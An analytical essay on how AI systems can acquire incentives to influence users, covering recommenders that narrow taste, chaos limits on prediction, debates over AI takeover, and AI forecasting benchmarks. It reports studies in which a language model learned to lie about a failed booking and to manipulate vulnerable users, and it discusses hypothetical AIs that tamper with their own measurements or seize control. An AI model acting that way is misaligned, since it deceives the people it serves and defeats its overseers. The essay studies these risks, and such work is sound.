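Designers can often rule out a control incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the score. With such a path, some numbers produce a control incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, the two plans tie at a horizon of four rounds. Showing only ordinary items is then one of the best plans, and it gains nothing from narrowing, so there is no control incentive.

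The original taste affects clicks, so a recommender would benefit from being able to choose it. But the recommender has no control incentive over it, because the taste existed before the recommender chose any items, and so no arrow runs from the items to the taste. If sleep does not affect clicks, the recommender has no control incentive over the user's sleep either, and any harm to it would be accidental, even if every good plan keeps the user up until two in the morning. Ward and colleagues show that intention also requires a path from the agent's choice through the outcome to its goal. A control incentive concerns what would benefit an optimal agent, whereas intention concerns why a particular agent acted.

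The diagram also suggests a way to redesign the recommender. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's taste then adds no reward. In the numerical example, the model would predict 0.4 clicks for a sensational item in every round, so ordinary items would bring more reward at every horizon. However, this works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. A model trained on clicks from users whose taste had already narrowed might predict 0.8 and bring the problem back.

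Designers need to know the causal structure before they can draw the diagram. They know some of it already because they decide what the reward depends on. But they also have to know whether the items affect taste, and if they wrongly leave out that arrow, the diagram will show no control incentive when there is one. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is and are hard to use for causal relationships that change over time.

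### Removing the reward from one path

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this kind of redesign in their 2022 work on path-specific objectives. The designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it and that deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A user's political views might qualify, since few people would trust a company to decide which views its software should promote. The agent still affects the delicate part, but it gets no reward for what it achieves through those effects.

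The calculation needs a default, such as a policy of recommending items at random. The designer estimates how the user's taste would develop under the default and then scores each plan as if taste had developed that way. Everything else still responds to the plan. If the default shows only ordinary items, ten sensational items score 4.0 and ten ordinary ones score 5.0. If a default policy is too hard to simulate, the designer can use a forecast of how taste normally changes or, more crudely, assume that it stays the same.

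Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer had thought to subtract 11 for pushing, that plan would have scored −1. The path-specific agent needs no such penalty. Its score assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to help the person out of the river, because removing an incentive to cause a change does not create an incentive to prevent or reverse it.

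Before using the method, the designer needs a causal diagram, at least a partial measurement of the delicate state, and an estimate of how that state would develop by default. The designer must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Experiments alone cannot generally provide the required score over several rounds, because nobody can observe a user who has watched the sensational items but has the later taste of someone who hasn't. The designer therefore has to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

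Even a perfect calculation removes only the incentive to influence the delicate state, so Farquhar and colleagues require that state to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Suppose a second user initially clicks on sensational items 0.6 times a round. A path-specific recommender would show these items because 0.6 is more than 0.5. After three rounds this user's taste would narrow too, by accident but with the same harm to the user.

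### Finding the route by trial and error

None of these definitions requires the planner to foresee the effect the way a person would. For example, a recommender might have no world model and only one adjustable number, p, the probability that the next item is sensational. Training raises or lowers p slightly and keeps the change if the average number of clicks over ten rounds goes up.

At p = 0, the recommender averages 5.0 clicks. As p rises, the average first falls, to about 4.77 when p is just under a third, because sensational items reduce clicks and three in a row are rare. It then rises to about 4.93 at p = 0.5 and 6.8 at p = 1. A recommender that starts by choosing evenly between the two kinds of item will therefore end up showing only sensational ones, while one that starts at p = 0.2 will end up showing only ordinary ones. The first recommender exploits the user's taste without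 representing it, but only because its early choices were varied enough to produce some runs of three sensational items.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that something similar can happen even when designers try to prevent it. They call a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. In one test, an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but lowers the next one by a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting.

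The researchers set the discount factor to 0 so that each agent would learn only from its immediate reward and would therefore defect. The policy was again a single number, the probability of defecting. With a simple learning method, agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents that had cooperated in the previous round received the benefit in the current one, so the copying step tended to select them.

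Agents sometimes cooperated even without copying. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It chose at random in only a tenth of the rounds and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate, so it often repeated its last action. Most of its cooperation therefore came right after cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and most of its defection came right after defection, which gave −0.5. The two estimates stayed close together, although defecting always earned a higher reward in the current round.

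The researchers could largely prevent this with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's cooperation benefits the next learner in that copy. They made the environments tiny so that the incentive would be easy to find. The experiments show that a designer who knows only the agent's own learning rule cannot infer what training will select.

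### Recommenders that shift preferences

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and those who liked their recommendations came back more often. Users' preferences were therefore bound to change, and the researchers tested whether population-based training would make them change more.

In 20 paired trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Better predictions alone could explain some of this change, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. But when the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training still produced more change when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Only fairly good predictors seemed able to benefit from making their users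 easier to predict. Context swapping, which had worked in the small tests, did not work well here.

Farquhar and colleagues later tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with users' interests as the delicate state. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But they still drifted, even, to some extent, when the recommendations were random. The reduction suggests that ordinary training had produced some of the drift because drift raised the score. The rest came from users getting used to what they saw, and removing the incentive could not prevent that.

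Recommenders can also learn directly from long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained this way with a myopic one, again using simulated users. The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point. The myopic one did so less strongly, although it had no incentive to change preferences for later gain.

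To decide which changes might be unwanted, Carroll and colleagues compare the engagement that recommended items produce with the engagement the same items would have produced if the user's preferences had developed in some trusted way, for example as they would have under random recommendations. In the numerical example, if taste would otherwise have stayed the same, the difference is 6.8 − 4.0 = 2.8 clicks. On their measure, the long-horizon recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one was 40% worse than a third recommender penalised for such shifts in preferences. The measure does not distinguish shifts that are a means to engagement from accidental ones, and it can penalise harmless changes, such as a new interest that the user is glad to have.

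They also trained a model on records of past interactions to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences. In the simulation, it did almost as well as a method given the true rules. Engineers could use such a forecast before release to check whether their diagram needs an arrow from items to taste. The forecast depends on knowing how users choose between items given their preferences, and on past data varied enough to cover what the new recommender might do.

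### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found comparable behaviour in a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model already trained by its developers to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each cycle, the model talked to these users, and training then made the replies they liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely. The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles.

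In one kind of situation, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. The user's false belief was a means to a higher rating, and it worked only because the user could not check.

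In another simulated scenario, a user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and give the model better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This is the closest parallel to the recommender, because the model changes what a person does and then gets better ratings as a result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

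The counterfactual test gives a different result for their simulated therapy conversations. The users already want to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approve of replies that encourage them. The model learned to give that encouragement, but it received its rating immediately, so the same reply would earn the same thumbs up whether or not the user went on to take the drugs. Any relapse would therefore be an accidental side effect, and the user's approval would be the means.

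When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It behaved normally with most of the others. The training method had no special procedure for finding such a strategy and relied on random variation among the model's replies and on the ratings. The model may still have made predictions about its users, since language models contain a lot of information about people, but training could produce the manipulation without the model planning it.

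Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the behaviour only slightly, though the model did better on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation, much as in Arbital's story of the blocked drugs.

The experiments with recommenders and language models date from 2020 to 2024, and all used simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers had chosen. They show that systems can learn through training to exploit such weaknesses, but they don't measure how common the weaknesses are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough for a system to learn manipulation, and they expect stronger training methods to make it more effective.

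The trained model was also allowed to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. Asking such a model why it encouraged a user would therefore be a poor substitute for changing how training rewards that encouragement and retraining the model.

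## How far ahead consequences can be predicted in principle

Training can find a route to a goal through a side effect by trial and error if the route comes up often enough. But a planner has to predict the result of a route that is new or that it can try only once. In some systems, such prediction is impossible beyond a fairly short time, and greater intelligence extends that time only a little.

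### Why small errors grow

A system shows *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different ones. Mathematicians call such systems *chaotic*, although they may follow exact rules with no randomness at all. The difficulty is that nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. If the initial error is d, then after time t it has grown to about

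d·exp(kt)

Here k is the rate of growth, and 1/k is the *Lyapunov time*, in which the error grows about 2.7 times. If a prediction is useful as long as its error stays below D, it fails after about

(1/k)·ln(D/d)

How far ahead we can predict grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement helps very little. Measuring a thousand times more finely extends the prediction by a time of about 6.9/k, and measuring a million times more finely extends it by only twice that.

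AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this result to question the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to weaker ones.

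Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a frictionless table with three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. If the ball is slightly off course, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, it is at least five times as far off course as before. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can therefore predict about three bounces before the error is as large as a bumper's radius. Aiming a million times more accurately, to within the width of an atom, would extend this to about twelve bounces.

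Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which an object's position and velocity cannot both be exact. This probably underestimates how far ahead prediction is possible. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle alone would allow a position accurate to around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Even that would extend the prediction only to about 22 bounces, and the vibration of the atoms in the ball and bumpers would probably ruin it sooner.

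AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days. Beyond that, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere is less accurate than the historical averages for the same place. Those averages still show how often it rains in March, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next March.

### Exact futures and average effects

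AI Impacts also recounts a story people tell about superintelligence. An AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends in tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous because the chain is bound to pass through something chaotic, but adds that few people's concerns about AI depend on such plans.

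The human brain may be one such chaotic link. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which single neurons and small networks behaved chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. When neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically under a second, so a brain scan a thousand times finer would extend an exact prediction by only a few seconds. A planner probably could not manipulate someone by testing messages on a simulation of their brain. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people tend to react.

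The recommender only has to predict that three sensational items raise the average click rate on later ones from 0.4 to 0.8, not whether a user will click on the seventh item. Similarly, a casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can set the odds so that it makes money over many spins.

Predicting an exact future is much harder than raising the probability of an outcome, so chaos is a serious obstacle to plans that need a precise sequence of events but much less of one to plans that only need better odds. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger eventually changes the weather. It may change which days are wet, but nobody could know in advance that it would make a wet day more likely, so a planner who wanted rain would have no reason to lift one. By contrast, showing sensational items causes a lasting shift in the average in a known direction.

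### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use a related argument to question whether AI could take control away from humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, and assume for the sake of argument that some AI will be able to plan over years. But they argue that for humanity to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be the only powerful AIs in several key domains. Otherwise, people aided by AIs with short-term goals could keep up with the long-term ones.

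A short-term goal, in this sense, is one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as winning a chess game, designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that can only be given as a huge tree of moves, with a reply to every possible response. The company would have to follow this strategy blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak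 and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that cognitive skill improves predictions less as the horizon grows. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin over a short period. Over longer periods, everyone's errors grow until the best forecaster does no better than the rule. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer.

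They add that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so even a complex system might be able to justify its advice to a simpler checker. And if an AI's performance depends mainly on data and computing power, it can't improve indefinitely by rewriting its own code.

In comments on *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the piece misapplies chaos theory. Weather stays within a fixed range, so knowing its starting state eventually gives no better forecast than the long-run average. Resources and technology have grown for a long time without settling into such a range, which leaves room for long-term planning. The reply to her was that a simple baseline can capture the predictable part of these trends, while complicated rules are more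 sensitive to noise.

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits when a system is chaotic, but points out that good rules of thumb may be hard to find. It also thinks that humans with narrow AI are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

The recommender's plan is within the range where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well, since it takes five rounds to work and can be explained in one sentence. In the discussion of the essay, Barak said he expects companies to demand progress on some concrete measure at each step. A company that did this would reject the plan, because sensational items get fewer clicks at first. But this protection would come from the company's rule and not from any difficulty in predicting the plan's effects.

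### Evidence from Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman use scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that long-term decisions depend less on cognitive skill. For each occupation, the table shows men's average score, in standard deviations above the general average, and average annual earnings in Swedish kronor.

| Occupation | Score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
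| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Member of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economist | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Medical doctor | +1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than chief executives, although the heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

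This doesn't follow. Suppose success depended equally on nine independent traits, including intelligence, and firms hired people whose combined scores were in the top 1%. Those hired would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, close to the figure for heads of large firms. Yet more intelligence would help each of them as much as an equal gain in any other trait. AI Impacts makes a similar point about charisma.

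The figures for chief executives suggest the opposite. Barak and Edelman count decisions as longer-term when they involve more people as well as more time. By that definition, heads of large firms have the longest-term jobs of the three groups, and they have the highest scores. The data cover only differences between people, so they can't show how useful a much larger advantage would be.

### Reinforcement learning since 2022

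When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. One general reason, they suggested, is that when a system receives a reward only after H steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal shrinks exponentially with H. AlphaZero had an advantage because chess allows few moves at each turn and a program can return to any position to try a different move.

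Their description of the field is now out of date. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned largely from whether its final answers were right, even when the reasoning before them ran to thousands of tokens.

The chance of success declines exponentially with the number of steps, but how steeply depends on how good the system is initially. A system that avoids dead ends 90% of the time at each step gets through 50 steps in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with about 60% for a system that avoids them 99% of the time. Language models start with a large advantage because they have already learned from human writing. Developers can also let them attempt the same problem many times and check the answers automatically.

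Most of these problems count as short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition. The progress therefore contradicts their pessimism about reinforcement learning but fits their prediction that AI would do best on work that people can check. It is weaker evidence about strategies lasting years, because nobody can check their results quickly or repeat them under the same conditions. How long current systems can sustain a plan has to be measured.

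Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short-term objectives would not reliably produce long-term goals unless the two were connected. They imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code and could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now in return for easy passes later. They call this worry unfounded because training rewards each task separately. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues give reason for caution, since some agents trained only on immediate reward still kept choosing an action whose benefit came a round later.

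Developers could also lengthen the horizon by accident. A commenter on the essay describes an AI that tampers with the measurements of its work. If its developers discover the tampering later and train against it, the AI may learn to avoid only the tampering they would eventually catch. Its behaviour would then depend on what happens long after each task. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that short-term training might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI designed to have such goals.

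### Steering instead of predicting

An agent may be able to control a system it cannot predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments like Heninger's, gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its swings can be chaotic, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. There is then no need to predict the chaotic swings, because the vibration prevents them.

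Controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors before they grow too large. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bumper, and the next nudge would reduce it again, so the player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. AI Impacts says that corrections must come faster than the Lyapunov time and must act on the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies. To control a brain completely, someone would have to make precise microscopic changes at some places inside it more than once a second.

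The recommender needs far less control. It can track how a user responds to each item and change the next one, so it can abandon a plan that isn't working and doesn't have to keep the user's thoughts on a fixed path.

Another strategy is to stay where prediction is easy. Professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Heninger treats this as evidence of a limit, because the players succeed by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually consists of avoiding chaotic situations. Both points are sound, because chaos limits how long anyone can keep the ball between the bumpers, but a player can earn a high score without doing that.

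A planner might also make its surroundings more predictable. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world. It cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. A recommender's surroundings include its users, so if people with narrower taste are easier to predict, the limit on prediction gives the recommender another reason to narrow it.

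### One workable route

A reader of Barak and Edelman objects that an AI needs to find only one complicated strategy that beats human planning, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a similar argument. It adds that a simple version of the chaos argument would wrongly imply that humans can't plan either. Any argument that humans are near the limit of prediction would have to show that they have already found most of the world's useful regularities.

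If long-range planning offers no advantage, a capable AI could choose a short plan instead. One commenter on the essay suggests that it would use its engineering skill to break into computer networks. This is a good reply to the claim that limited foresight makes AI safe, but making it means conceding that the most elaborate schemes are unlikely.

A planner that needs only one workable plan still has to recognise it, which makes the search harder. If the planner compares thousands of plans using forecasts with random errors, the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. The planner will discover this if it can test its plans, but not if it has only one chance.

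### When the taste may not narrow

The recommender's incentive can survive a good deal of uncertainty. Let p now stand for the probability, earlier called s, that three sensational items narrow the user's taste. A recommender that returns to ordinary items after a failure gains from trying, on average, when

T > 3 + 1/p

The table compares this plan with one that keeps showing sensational items even if the attempt fails.

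| Probability p | Returning to ordinary items pays when T exceeds | Continuing regardless pays when T exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 13 | never |
| 0.01 | 103 | never |

If the recommender can't go back after a failure, the plan never yields a net gain in clicks when p is 0.25 or less. If it can go back, uncertainty delays the incentive but does not remove it, because a failed attempt loses only 0.3 clicks while the gain from a successful one keeps growing.

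This depends on the narrowing being permanent. Suppose instead that a narrowed taste has a probability r of returning to normal after each round, and that the recommender detects when this happens. A successful attempt then brings 1/r good rounds on average, even with an unlimited horizon, so an attempt is worthwhile only if p is greater than r. For example, if one attempt in ten succeeds and a fifth of narrowed tastes recover each round, an attempt isn't worthwhile at any horizon.

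The recommender, or its training procedure, also needs a reasonable estimate of p. A video service can get one easily by trying the three items on a thousand users. It would lose 300 clicks, and if p is 0.1, the estimate would typically be within about 0.01 of the truth. At a horizon of 53 rounds, the plan gains 1.2 clicks per user if p is 0.1, or 1.2 million across a million users, but loses 0.15 clicks per user if p is 0.01. A planner with a ten-year strategy for one company can't run a thousand trials, so it has to get its estimate from a model of the world. That makes unnoticed effects on many similar users a more plausible way for a planner to reach its goal than a single elaborate scheme.

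### Errors that compound and errors that feedback corrects

Long plans can fail even when no part of them is chaotic. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

Feedback can greatly increase the number of steps a planner can complete. Suppose that a planner fails at one step in a hundred, but notices and repairs nine in ten of these failures before continuing. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 0.90. The chance stays above one half for almost 700 steps, ten times as many as without repairs, even though the planner is no better at getting a step right the first time.

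A planner can make these repairs only if it can still act after a failure, so they would not help a recommender that the engineers switched off after its first failed attempt.

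## What current AI systems can foresee and carry out

An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes may finish a long task without having foreseen much of it. So the length of the tasks an AI system completes is poor evidence of how far ahead it predicts, and researchers have to test prediction separately.

### Forecasting world events

AI systems do best relative to people when they forecast events they can't influence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the systems can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems make their forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Others are about future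 values in public databases, such as economic statistics or share prices.

The scoring builds on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake makes the score much worse. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

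The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The most accurate system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability.

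"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so FRI estimated how they would have done on the new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But FRI concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

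The results on market questions need further qualification because forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared every ForecastBench entrant with a forecaster who copies that price. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the price. None had reliably done better, after Dominus allowed for the chance that one of so many would get lucky. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to doing so. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both had learned to stay close to someone else's good estimate.

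Forecasting tournaments provide a second line of evidence. When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a benchmark for AI forecasters in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead. It projected that AI systems would overtake the wider Metaculus community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. One developer built the winner in less than 150 hours.

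The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches and attributes AI systems' success mainly to research. The systems can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This advantage comes from knowing more about the present and the past, and doesn't require working out a long chain of effects.

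The forecasting horizons are also short. The Cup covers about four months. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first scores can't show how well it predicts events a year away. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems that match superforecasters may have a similar advantage, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years.

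### Forecasts that depend on an action

A planner has to predict what would happen if it took one action and compare that with what would happen if it took another.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes two kinds of forecast. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, for example of a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A *causal forecast* estimates how much the election result itself would change the chance of a weak economy. The two can differ because a weak economy in 2026 might both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027.

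The recommender could make the same mistake. Suppose that an older version of the service showed sensational items only to users whose taste was already narrow, and that these users clicked 0.8 times a round. A forecaster trained on those records would correctly predict 0.8 clicks per sensational item as long as the old service kept choosing who saw them. But if it used the same figure to plan for a user with ordinary taste, it would predict 8.0 clicks from ten sensational items. If sensational items didn't actually narrow anyone's taste, it would get only 4.0, fewer than the 5.0 from ten ordinary items.

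The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's account and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts quoted in that account expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still behind the best superforecasters. They also suggest building causal forecasts from many conditional ones. A forecaster could list ten relevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the economy is already weak, and estimate the outcome for each of the 1,024 combinations. A language model could do this at moderate cost, though no person would. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

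Such forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. The forecaster reads a report on the state of a game, answers questions about later turns, and receives a score as soon as the computer has played those turns. Researchers can also run two copies of the same game with one difference between them and measure its effects.

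*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses this benchmark to test forecasts over several horizons, for example whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. Most trends in the game continue, but wars and conquests sometimes break them, so a forecaster can do well by extrapolating and then fail badly by trusting a trend too much. According to the paper's subtitle, more capable language models make worse forecasts "when it matters most". If that holds beyond the game, a planner's forecasts could improve on average while getting worse in the rare cases that decide whether a plan succeeds. It may not hold, and *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on Freeciv, carries a warning that good results on it do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

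### Predicting what other people will do

The recommender has to predict only its user, but many plans also depend on other people who are making their own plans. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models in settings where several actors make decisions, events continue even if the agent does nothing, and the agent sees only part of what is happening.

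One of their settings is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. The researchers took records of human games played without negotiation and asked models to predict the next board in two tasks. In Task J, for "joint action", the model is given the orders of all seven players. In Task S, it takes one player's point of view and is given only that player's orders.

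The relation between the tasks is a sum over everything the others might do:

P(next board | history, own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | history, own orders) × P(next board | history, all orders)

The rules of Diplomacy determine the result of any set of orders, so the second factor on the right depends on knowing the rules. Task J tests only that factor. Task S also tests the first, which requires forecasting six other players' orders. A model that guessed each opponent's orders correctly 80% of the time, independently of the rest, would guess all six correctly only 26% of the time.

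The table shows how often each method predicted the whole board correctly.

| Method | All players' orders known | Only own orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Diplomacy records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol, given instructions only | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Assume that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on 20,000 examples, beat the much larger GPT-6-Sol in both tasks. Without training on the game, GPT-6-Sol did no better than a rule that treats every visible order as successful.

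This is a strict standard, because a single misplaced fleet makes a board wrong, but a more lenient one gives similar results. Ni and colleagues also scored the predictions unit by unit with F1, which penalises both missing and invented units. Qwen3-8B scored 97.7 out of 100 when it was given everyone's orders and 84.3 when it was given only its own. Assuming that no unit moves scores 81.5, so most of what the model got right in the second task was what stayed the same. In the phases when armies and fleets move, it predicted the whole board correctly only 1.8% of the time.

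It is unclear how much scores in Task S could improve, since two people facing the same board may choose differently and even a perfect predictor would score below 100%. In Task J, a perfect predictor would score 100%. Model size made little difference for Qwen3 in Task S, where a version with about a fifth as many parameters scored 20.1%, almost the same as the larger one. Asking the models to predict the other players' behaviour as well as the board raised GPT-6-Sol's score from 7.5% to 11.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 20.8% to 22.9%.

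The other setting is Polymarket, a prediction market on which people trade shares in future events. A model had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 65.5% when it knew every trader's order and 60.2% when it knew only one trader's, a much smaller drop than in Diplomacy. Ni and colleagues explain that a large order can move the price by itself. When the trader placed such an order, information about the other traders barely helped.

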